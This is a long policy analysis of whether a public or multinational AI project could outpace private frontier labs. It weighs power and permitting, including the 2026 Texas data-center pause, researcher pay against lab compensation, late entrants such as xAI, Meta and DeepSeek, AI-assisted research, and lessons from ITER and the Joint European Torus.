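| What a state controls | What private developers already get | What a state could reserve for its project |
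|---|---|---|
| Public land | Sites at nuclear laboratories and air bases | The best sites, with no private tenants |
| Environmental review | Shorter federal reviews | Temporary exemptions for government-owned plants |
| The connection queue | Faster rules for all large users | First place |
| Existing power plants | Long contracts, especially with nuclear plants | Emergency orders to deliver power |
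| New power plants | On-site gas plants | Rated orders for turbines and transformers |

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose land at Oak Ridge, Paducah, Savannah River and the Idaho National Laboratory for private data centers and power plants. The same month, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centers, and in October the Air Force offered developers land on five bases. Since early 2025, Britain has been designating AI Growth Zones, where the government helps private developers with planning permission and grid connections.

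Regulators are also trying to shorten the queue for everyone. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six grid operators to reconsider their rules for large users, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* (2026). The orders cover users above 50 MW (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). The American Action Forum, a think tank, says the orders set deadlines of 30 and 60 days, whereas an ordinary rule would have taken two to five years. The stated aim is a "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory" connection, and a government that moved its own project to the front of the queue would violate the commitment to non-discrimination.

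The developers of the largest data center campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run their own off-grid power, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts 47 GW of on-site gas projects planned for American data centers. *The IEA Weighs in* reports 70 GW of on-site capacity proposed at data centers but only 5.6 GW under construction, and adds that the IEA considers such power more expensive and harder to keep reliable than grid power. But it can be quick. xAI built the first Colossus in just over four months, and ran gas turbines there before it had air permits for them.

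The powers in the last column of the table are the ones that could give a public project a real advantage, but most of them would leave other electricity users worse off. If the project took GE Vernova's turbines, utilities that had ordered them would wait longer. Redirecting existing plants would be harder still. Berg and Ho calculated that expanding the planned site in Abilene, Texas, to 7.4 GW would take about 2 percent of the state's generating capacity, and that doing the same at Homer City would take 6 percent of Pennsylvania's, which they thought residents would barely notice. At 18.5 GW, residents would certainly notice, because the shares rise to about 10 and 29 percent.

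Priority for power and permits could save the project several months. Its lead could shrink from 17 months to 5 because a cluster ten times larger may take an extra year to build, and priority could recover part of that year. The project would gain no advantage over the labs if the government sped up their sites by as much.

### The Texas pause

A government can also slow data centers down. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused approval of new data-center connections until officials had audited the projects. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was then tracking connection requests totaling 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers.

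The pause interrupted a process that was already slow. In June, state regulators had approved a plan to study all qualifying projects of 75 MW or more together, according to the Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). The resulting transmission plan was not due until the fall of 2027. Most applicants had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, by July 24, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The governor paused the process ten days after that deadline.

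Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists three exemptions from the pause: data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, those that made their own power and stayed off the grid, and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. The lawyers writing for Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider starting up without an ERCOT connection.

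Abbott then narrowed the exemptions on September 21 by telling the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers until ERCOT finished its review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. A site with its own gas generators still needed an air permit, so staying off the grid no longer exempted it from the pause. The agency's automated system kept approving some construction permits until officials shut it down and required paper applications.

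The threat of refusal did raise the response rate. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey about their water and power use, but 93 percent of 465 projects responded during the audit.

The environmental agency resumed permitting in mid-November, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* says that SpaceX soon received an air permit for a $24 billion data center. But Abbott had lost re-election on November 3, and his successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January, to last until the legislature passes stricter laws.

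A public project with a site in Texas would face the same risk, because a treaty among national governments does not bind state regulators. FERC has little authority over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas. Building on federal land would help with zoning but would not by itself provide a grid connection.

A government could in principle use such a pause to hold back the private labs while exempting its own project. But the labs would keep their existing data centers and could build in other states or abroad. Their growth would stop only if every possible host refused them, which would amount to a ban on private frontier training.

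### Where the project could find power

Belfield expected Canada, France and Scandinavia to contribute cheap electricity. One rough measure of spare power is how much more a country exports than it imports. France's net exports in 2024 were about 89 terawatt-hours, which is an average of

89,000 gigawatt-hours / 8,760 hours ≈ 10 GW.

| Host | Net exports in 2024, as average power | Conditions for large data centers |
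|---|---|---|
| France | About 10 GW | Government-selected sites and a faster connection procedure |
| Sweden and Norway | About 6 GW together | Most of the surplus is in the north, where demand is low |
| Canada | Unreliable, because drought reduced hydropower | Several provinces ration connections |
| United States | None to speak of | Long queues in the main markets, but the most experience with very large sites |

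France has the strongest case on spare power. The state owns the utility EDF, which generates most of the country's electricity, and in February 2025 the government offered developers 35 sites it considered ready for data centers. France's average surplus would cover the 4.3 to 8.3 GW that a threefold run would need, though probably not in a cold spell, when French homes need the power for heating. France's neighbors would also have to replace the electricity they now buy from France.

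Sweden and Norway could supply one or two very large sites. Canada has plenty of hydropower, but its provinces control it. Alberta has limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 MW through 2028, barely more than New Carlisle uses. Quebec requires government permission for any connection of 5 MW or more.

The United States has little spare power in the places where developers most want it, but it can add more. MacAskill thinks electricity is cheaper there than in most of the other likely founding countries, and that supply would be easier to expand than in many of them. Investors seem to agree, since Uptime Intelligence finds that North America accounted for 80 percent of the power planned in 2025 proposals for giant data centers. Germany and the Netherlands, two of the other founders in MacAskill's plan, look like poor hosts, because Latitude Media reports that a connection takes about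 seven years in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. France and the Nordic countries are not among his founders, so his project would have to recruit them as later members to use their electricity.

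## Could it hire the researchers it needs?

A public project could afford to match the frontier labs' pay, but most public pay rules would stop it from doing so. It would also have to persuade researchers to give up shares in their companies and, in some cases, to move abroad, get a security clearance and stop publishing.

### What the labs pay

Frontier labs pay partly in cash and partly in equity, which means shares or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Equity usually vests (becomes the employee's own) in stages over about four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the part that hasn't vested.

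British law requires OpenAI's London subsidiary to publish accounts, so its pay is unusually well documented. In 2025 it had an average of 110 employees and spent £87.4 million on wages and £167.8 million on share awards, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). Including pensions and other benefits, the total was about £2.3 million per employee, roughly £800,000 of it salary. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) converts the average to $3.1 million, about twice the previous year's. The office also employs sales and policy staff, so its researchers probably earn more than the average.

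OpenAI's American pay follows the same pattern. Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed*, which draws on federal filings for foreign hires, reports base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists. Jacobs' *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, which uses figures the company gave investors, reports that equity adds an average of about $1.5 million per employee across some 4,000 employees.

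*Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026. Annualized, that is $1.3 million per employee, including about $460,000 in cash. The full figure is higher because accounting rules kept one large class of share awards out of the accounts until the company went public. The same article puts the remaining cost of those awards at $24.1 billion over about two years, which would add more than $2 million a year per employee.

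The largest offers came from Meta in 2025. Jacobs reports packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for senior researchers, and in rare cases as much as $1 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a Meta spokesman denied that anyone received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation.

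### What public bodies can pay

| Employer | Pay | Approximate dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, London | Average for all staff in 2025, with equity | 3.1 million |
| Anthropic, London | Average cost per employee in 2024, with equity | 750,000 |
| CERN | Top of the ordinary scale, roughly 20,000 Swiss francs a month, free of national income tax | 300,000 |
| US civil service | Cap on the main pay scale in 2026 | 197,200 |
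| UK AI Security Institute | Top of its advertised range, £145,000 | 193,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute | Top of its advertised range for researchers, £58,482 | 78,000 |

The Anthropic figure comes from City AM's *Anthropic*, and the last figure from job adverts by The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for AI and data science.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, already stretches civil service pay rules. One of its adverts, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, lists total pay of £145,000, made up of a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The average OpenAI employee in London still received about 16 times as much.

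Joining an existing international pay system would not help much. The United Nations sets professional pay by comparison with the best-paid national civil service, which in practice is the American one. Even with cost-of-living supplements, its most senior officials earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

Juijn and colleagues' budget for the European plan assumes an average salary of €500,000, which would exceed Anthropic's cash pay but not its pay with equity. The Centre for Future Generations later recommended setting up the institution as an EU Joint Undertaking, which it says offers the flexibility "to act like a dynamic tech startup". But existing Joint Undertakings hire under the EU's staff regulations, whose ordinary scale ends at roughly €300,000. The project would therefore need an exemption in its founding law to pay its average employee the budgeted salary.

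### What matching the labs would cost

Suppose the project hired 1,000 researchers at $5 million a year each, well above the average at OpenAI's London office:

1,000 × $5 million = $5 billion a year.

That is 0.7 percent of the four largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026, and about 0.01 percent of the combined GDP of MacAskill's nine founding countries. Paying all 3,000 people in Juijn and colleagues' plan at that rate would cost $15 billion, a third of the estimate for OpenAI's research budget this year. A few offers as large as Meta's would add comparatively little.

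A government would find it harder than a lab to fund researchers' pay, because about two thirds of the pay at OpenAI's London office and at Anthropic is equity, which dilutes other shareholders but uses no cash. A public project has no shares to give, so it would have to pay the whole amount from its budget. Like the labs, it could retain people by holding back part of their pay for four years.

A salary also could not reproduce the gains of Anthropic's early employees. The average outstanding option let its holder buy a share for $2.89, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, and the company sold shares to the public in November for $83, about 29 times as much. A new recruit cannot expect the same gain, because another 29-fold rise from $1.5 trillion would make Anthropic worth $43 trillion, more than the yearly output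 of the United States. Equity in a large lab is now closer to ordinary pay, which a government can match.

Politics is the bigger obstacle. The US president earns $400,000, and legislators would have to defend paying a thousand public employees more than ten times as much. Paying just one employee that much has caused political trouble for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the American government, whose board sets executive pay by comparison with private utilities. In 2020 President Trump dismissed the board's chairman over the outsourcing of jobs and demanded a new chief executive who would earn no more than $500,000. The board kept its existing chief executive, who was earning about $10 million a year by 2023.

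American voters accept some very high public salaries. In most states the highest-paid public employee is a university football or basketball coach, and several earn more than $10 million a year. But the biggest college teams cover much of their coaches' pay from tickets, broadcasting and donations, while taxpayers would have to fund all the salaries at a research project with no revenue.

### Ways around the pay rules

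Governments have several ways to pay scientists more than the civil service allows.

| Route | Example | Limit on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Special authority within government | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | About $380,000, for a handful of specialists |
| National laboratory run by a contractor | Los Alamos | Government reimbursed up to about $671,000 per person in 2025, with possible exceptions for scientists |
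| Independent public company | Tennessee Valley Authority | Whatever the board and politicians will accept |
| Secondment | Researchers on loan from a company | The company's own pay scale, if it keeps paying them |

The contractor-run laboratory looks like the most promising model in the United States. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government from 1943 until 2006 and still belongs to the group that runs it. Staff at such laboratories work for the contractor, so the civil service pay scale doesn't apply. The law limits how much of each person's pay the government will reimburse, but lets agencies make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A project could ask for such exceptions without new legislation, though exceptions for a thousand people would be hard to call narrow.

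Britain is moving some AI work outside the civil service. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints a government announcement of October 2026, describes an AI Biosecurity Lab that will be an independent non-profit with the autonomy to attract people from industry. The government is giving it £100 million. EFAI's founders have also chosen a non-profit company for their laboratory, which should leave it freer to set salaries than a ministry.

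Secondments work best when the employer loses nothing by lending its staff. In January 2026 Britain brought in a group of AI specialists for a year with $1 million from Meta, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. They build open-source tools for councils and public services. OpenAI would have no reason to lend its best engineers to a project meant to overtake it, and it would worry about its trade secrets if it did.

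Mixed arrangements can also cause resentment. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England that Euratom and European governments began in the 1970s, British staff worked for the UK's atomic energy authority, while many of their colleagues had better-paid European contracts. The British staff sued, and a European court sided with them in 1996. A joint AI project that borrowed staff from nine governments with different pay scales could expect similar disputes.

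MacAskill's plan avoids most of these difficulties because the project would hire whole labs as contractors. The researchers would stay with their current employers and presumably keep their pay. But the project would then depend on the companies it might otherwise have displaced.

### What researchers want besides money

Some scientists accept lower pay for more freedom. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers, and compared the offers each person had received. Employers that let researchers publish and follow their own interests offered the same scientist roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The discount disappeared when Stern ignored who had received each offer, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

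A discount of a quarter would still leave OpenAI's London average at $2.3 million, about 12 times AISI's top package. Stern's evidence also comes from early-career biologists, who did not have large holdings of unvested shares.

People who are already rich might accept a larger pay cut. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98 billion on paper, according to IBTimes UK, and about half had vested. Restrictions on selling are due to loosen after the company reports its 2026 results. Some researchers will then be able to take a public salary without lowering their standard of living.

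The labs' own experience also suggests that money alone is not enough to attract and keep researchers. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮Seerning cites from the data firm People in AI. In August 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match Meta's offers. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports him saying that some of his staff "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". The venture firm SignalFire calculated at the time that Anthropic was hiring 2.7 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.1 at Meta. Still, the employees who turned Meta down had a good chance of making a fortune at Anthropic. One candidate told Anthropic's interviewers that he would not be happy to see the shares fall to zero, even if the company had stopped its research for safety reasons.

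Researchers also want computing power. Juijn and colleagues argue that academics left for industry largely to test ideas at a scale universities could not afford. By the estimate used earlier, Anthropic will spend roughly $20 billion on research computing in 2026, or $3.8 million per employee and more per researcher. Juijn and colleagues' plan budgets €27 billion over three years for everything except salaries, or €3 million a year for each of the 3,000 staff. The project could therefore offer nearly as much computing power per person as Anthropic does. Labs also increasingly use computing for work that staff would otherwise do. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the list price of Anthropic's internal use of its own models has exceeded its payroll, excluding equity, since April 2026.

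Secrecy is a harder problem. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish, which universities can offer. A project that wanted to keep a lead would have to stop its researchers from publishing their best work. It could still let them publish openly on safety, where a lead matters less.

Security rules would then exclude some candidates. AISI's advert requires a clearance that takes at least two years of residence in Britain, and candidates must be willing to undergo a deeper check. American clearances for the most sensitive work normally require citizenship and can take most of a year. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A project limited to citizens of MacAskill's nine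 founding countries would lose many of those who studied in China, including people the private labs can employ now.

Location would also affect hiring. Juijn and colleagues cite a study that finds 55 percent of top AI talent in the United States and Britain. They want the staff in one large, well-connected city, with the data centers elsewhere. London would suit the project, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices. But according to Business Insider, Google DeepMind has used noncompete clauses to bar some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they leave. California, where most of the labs are, does not enforce these clauses.

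A project outside the United States might recruit researchers whom American immigration policy discourages. Since September 2025 employers have had to pay a $100,000 fee for many new skilled-worker visas. The fee hasn't stopped OpenAI, which recruited more than 60 people from abroad in the last three months of 2025, but a university or start-up may not be able to pay it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

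AISI offers the best evidence that a government can hire from the labs. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, but *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, puts the whole institute at roughly 100 people, less than three years after Britain founded it. They came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

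Some of the hires were senior. AISI says that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and that Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Juijn and colleagues say Irving's appointment attracted others. Younger people have also joined, including Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards and chose the job over one in San Francisco.

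Retention is harder to judge, because AISI does not appear to publish its staff turnover. A 2024 AISI advert offered a post of only 12 to 24 months. AISI's director is an interim appointment, and its website lists Irving as chief scientist on one page and former chief scientist on another. Short stays are common in the private labs too. The median researcher at Anthropic has been there for 0.8 years, though mainly because the company has grown so fast. A public project would need to keep its key people long enough to build a cluster and train a model at least once, which could take several years.

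Part of AISI's appeal to researchers would not carry over to a project that competed with the labs. Its recruitment notice *Expression of Interest- Red Team* promises early access to unreleased models from several labs. The labs allow this because AISI finds flaws for them to fix and sells nothing. They would have strong reason to refuse the same access to a project that was trying to take their customers.

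AISI is also tiny by comparison. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, enough to pay about 17 people $5 million each. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million. Anthropic added more than 4,000 employees in the 21 months to September 2026. AISI's staff test models rather than train them, so its success in hiring is weaker evidence that a public project could hire the engineers who keep a cluster of 100,000 chips running.

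### Would researchers who left over safety join?

Several researchers left the labs in 2026 with public warnings, and a project dedicated to safety might attract some of them. In October one of OpenAI's safety managers resigned, calling the company's culture "broken" and saying that AI companies were not being careful enough, according to Infobae. But not everyone who leaves wants to work at another lab. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February and said he hoped to study poetry.

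The people who have resigned publicly are also too few to staff a frontier project, and many worked on safety or policy. They could run a good safety department and might attract colleagues who stayed. The project would still need specialists in training data, reinforcement learning and large computing clusters, most of whom have shown no sign of wanting to leave their labs.

Public appeals have attracted far more people, but signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than changing jobs. Some of the signatories also distrust governments. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees backed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They might refuse to join a public project unless its founding treaty ruled out those uses.

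The choice between competing with the labs and banning their frontier work would also affect who applied. A researcher who left a lab because the labs were racing each other might see a public competitor as one more entrant in the race, and would probably prefer MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, which would ban private frontier work. Engineers who mainly want to build the most capable model they can would have less reason to care about that choice, and a ban would leave them few other places to build one.

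## Could a late starter catch up?

Private latecomers have come close to the frontier within two years, but none has taken a lasting lead. xAI started from nothing, Meta rebuilt an effort that had fallen behind, and DeepSeek worked with far fewer chips than its American rivals.

| | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Founded in March 2023 | Rebuilt after Llama 4, April 2025 | Founded in July 2023 |
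| First competitive model | Grok 3, February 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | R1, January 2025 |
| Time taken | 23 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Money | About $7 billion for AI servers in 2024 | $72 billion of capex in 2025, for all purposes | About $1.6 billion for servers |
| Chips | 200,000 | Equivalent of 1.1 million H100s at the end of 2024 | Perhaps 50,000 |
| Position in late 2026 | At least 8 points behind the leader on a broad index | Fourth in a ranking by users' votes | 26 points behind on the same index as xAI |

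*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) takes xAI's spending on servers from the research firm Omdia, as reported by the Financial Times. Dean estimated Meta's stock of chips himself and thought the company used only about 30 percent of them to develop general AI. The DeepSeek figures are SemiAnalysis estimates from early 2025 and include chips shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind the company.

### xAI's rise and fall

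Elon Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers, according to the encyclopedia entry *xAI (company)*. According to R&D World, the company trained Grok 2 on 8,000 chips before building the much larger Colossus for Grok 3. By July 2025 its next model, Grok 4, had beaten rival chatbots on several benchmarks, according to Booth (2025).

A public project that took the same 23 months would have to aim well beyond today's frontier. If private training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 22 times larger by the time it finished.

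xAI then fell behind. In May 2026, Grok 4.3 ranked 17th on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, according to 第一财经's *Grok 4.6一夜追平OpenAI，马斯克打了一场翻身仗* (2026). Three months later, Grok 4.6 scored 23 points higher, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026)). Some in the industry credit SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, for $60 billion in stock. But the purchase closed only in August, the month xAI released Grok 4.6, so most of any benefit must have come from working together beforehand.

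The recovery lasted about as long as most leads do now. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, on which Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with a best score of 58, and a Google model came sixth with 50. On November 10, Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). Anthropic had released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, the day before. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts its score on the index at 65.

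Musk predicts that Grok 5 will pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but his forecasts have been unreliable. In June he promised a completely new model every month for the rest of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) noted in September that this had not happened.

A shortage of money or chips does not explain xAI's position. Its AI capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 (*xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026). SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Sriram, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, 2026). At the end of September, SpaceX had 1.7 GW of computing capacity, nearly three times as much as a year earlier (Gulf News, *SpaceX revenue surges 161% to $14.6 billion in Q3*).

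SpaceX rents much of this capacity to its competitors. Willison (2026) quotes a company filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for space in the two Colossus data centers. Sriram reports that SpaceX now earns most of its AI revenue this way. A public project with a large cluster and a mediocre model could end up doing the same, especially since Juijn and colleagues suggest renting out the chips if their institution's research fails.

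### How close Meta and DeepSeek came

Meta had been training large models for years when Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. It then paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. It also made very large pay offers that unsettled its rivals.

By one measure, Meta has almost caught up. Arena, a website, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. In its ranking for November 16–22, 2026, reported by 宁明亮Seerning, Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,511 points and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. Under the standard formula for such ratings, the leader's expected share of wins in a direct comparison is

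1 / (1 + 10^(−16/400)) ≈ 52 percent.

Users barely notice a difference that small. But Arena measures which answers people like, and in 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 that ranked far above the version it released. No Meta model was among the top six on Artificial Analysis' October index.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost at $5.6 million, though that figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and failed trials. Its R1 model, which it built on V3, came close to matching OpenAI's o1 four months after o1 first appeared.

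DeepSeek has kept up with the leading labs on some tests but not others. In October 2026, its V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against the leader's 58, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. On one demanding programming test, however, it scored 28 percent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 percent. DeepSeek's record suggests that a public project could follow the frontier at low cost, but it gives little reason to think the project could take the lead that way.

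### What a newcomer can borrow

Published research saves a newcomer a lot of time. DeepSeek described R1's reinforcement learning in enough detail for other teams to reproduce parts of it within weeks. Researchers who change jobs also bring unpublished knowledge. xAI's founding team, for example, came largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established research groups. Trade-secret law bars researchers from taking documents to a new employer, but they can still use their general sense of what works.

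A project could also start from an open-weight model, skip the first stage of training and use its chips for reinforcement learning. The best candidate in October was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, which planned to release the weights by November 4. The model scored 46, so the project would begin 12 points behind the leader. But governments might refuse to build on a Chinese model whose training data they could not inspect, and the weights might have undiscovered flaws.

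Open-weight models trailed the leader on Artificial Analysis' index by 3 points before October. The gap grew to 12 after the firm moved most of the index to tests with private questions or answers and added more long practical tasks. A newcomer that used public test scores to choose an open-weight model to build on could therefore overestimate how much work it had saved.

A late starter would also need less compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 3.5 a year. If that continues, a project that took two years could match today's best model with about a twelfth of the compute, though the private labs would have better models by then.

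### What it would have to learn for itself

Labs rarely publish the methods that give them an advantage, and they publish even less about what failed. In April 2025 Meta announced a very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth, and then postponed it. Meta's engineers presumably know a good deal about what went wrong, but outsiders know little beyond the postponement, so they could spend months and a large amount of computing on the same mistake.

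A newcomer also needs software that keeps a cluster working when parts of it break. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or almost eight a day. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have

(419 / 54) × (100,000 / 16,384) ≈ 47 interruptions a day,

about one every half hour. The software has to find the faulty part, replace it and resume from a recent saved copy of the model. If each interruption stopped the whole cluster for 15 minutes, the chips would be idle for half the day.

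xAI was still rebuilding such systems three and a half years after its founding. According to IBTimes UK, it replaced two widely used software packages with its own code for Grok 4.8, with help from engineers at SpaceX's satellite business. Musk had expected the model to finish its first training stage in September, but on November 10 it was still going through reinforcement learning. xAI chose to rewrite the software in the hope of making better use of its chips, so the delay may pay off later. A public project would have to make the same choice between building on standard software and writing its own, probably with less experience.

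### AI that helps to build AI

The newest obstacle is that the leading labs use their own models to do research. Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, which is a reason for caution. Despite this increase, Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

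The two findings are compatible. Suppose the 26 percent measures research effort and supervision takes no time. Anthropic's staff do the other 74 percent, so the company gets

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as much research from the same number of people. A newcomer without a comparable model would need about a third more researchers to keep up, which a government could afford. The real gain is probably smaller, because supervision does take time and many experiments have to wait for chips.

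If the share kept rising, a public project could not make up the difference by hiring for long. At 50 percent, the same calculation gives twice as much research per person. At 90 percent it gives ten times as much, and no public project could hire ten times as many good researchers as a leading lab.

The system card puts an upper limit on how quickly a newcomer would now be falling behind. If AI doubled the pace of research, an incumbent would do two years' work in one, and a newcomer without that AI would fall another year behind every year. At 1.35 times the pace, the newcomer would lose about four months a year. Even that would use up half of the eight-month lead from a training run three times larger within a year.

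A newcomer could use AI in its own work by buying access to the models that the labs sell. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra also got the best score on TasteVal, a test meant to measure judgment about experiments. Critics have found serious problems with the test, but if models do acquire such judgment, a newcomer could buy some of what incumbents learned from their failures.

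The newcomer's disadvantage would then be the gap between the models that labs use internally and the ones they sell. But the labs might refuse to sell to it. OpenAI and Anthropic already prohibit customers from using their services to develop competing models. In 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming software.

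More chips would only partly help a late starter catch up. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 5 to 10 percent of its computing to run AI researchers and 35 percent for their experiments. With enough chips, a public project could match the computing used for experiments, but it would choose worse experiments because its AI researchers would run on a weaker model. The percentages are very uncertain because Dean's forecast is part of a scenario that assumes extremely fast progress.

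### How fast a group of governments could move

xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, according to a statement by Musk that Fortune (2024) quotes. Epoch AI says one to two years is more typical for a project of that size. The company saved time by using an empty factory, and one man could approve the site, the budget and the risks.

Every month of delay would shorten the lead a public project hoped to gain from a larger training run. The EU's gigafactory program has taken about two years just to collect bids.

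ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, is the standard cautionary example for joint projects. The EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operation to start in 2016. By 2024, the cost had passed €20 billion. The ITER organization then proposed a new schedule that would start research in 2034, 18 years late, and add another €5 billion.

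Part of the delay comes from how the members share the work. They contribute mostly components rather than money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. Europe and Japan split the work on the largest set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea split the work on the sections of the reactor's steel vessel. In 2022 ITER had to plan repairs because the edges of some vessel sections were too misshapen for its automatic welding tools. The central organization is responsible for assembling the reactor but does not control most of the manufacturers' contracts. Its council must also agree unanimously on some major decisions, such as appointing the director-general.

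An AI data center should be easier to build than ITER, which is the first machine of its kind, because the project could buy the same servers as everyone else. But if its members insisted on national shares, the project might end up with several smaller clusters of different designs, each needing its own software.

The Joint European Torus, the earlier fusion experiment in England, shows that governments can do better. Its members contributed mainly money, and a central team ordered the parts. The team built it in about five years, close to schedule and budget, but the member governments had first spent two years arguing over whether to put it in England or Germany.

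MacAskill's plan would avoid much of this, since the United States could decide most questions with its 52 percent of the votes. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads. The size of an ally's contribution affects which contracts its companies can bid for and how early it receives aircraft. Belfield counts joint decision-making as a disadvantage of including allies, and acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

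### Hiring a lab that already knows how

Even quick decisions would not guarantee good research. Critics of a centralized American project argue that progress depends on thousands of small choices about whom to promote, which experiments to run and how to fix faulty code. They think a badly managed organization could have ten times the budget of a good one and still achieve less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5 for a slightly lower score, which makes that much waste believable. A public project would also have to beat the best-run private lab.

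People usually reply that the project could contract an existing lab, as MacAskill proposes. The lab would bring its managers, engineers, software, unpublished methods and internal models, so the project would hardly be starting late. It could hire a different company to build the data centers. SpaceX already provides them for Anthropic and Google, and it has been much better at building clusters than at keeping its own models at the frontier.

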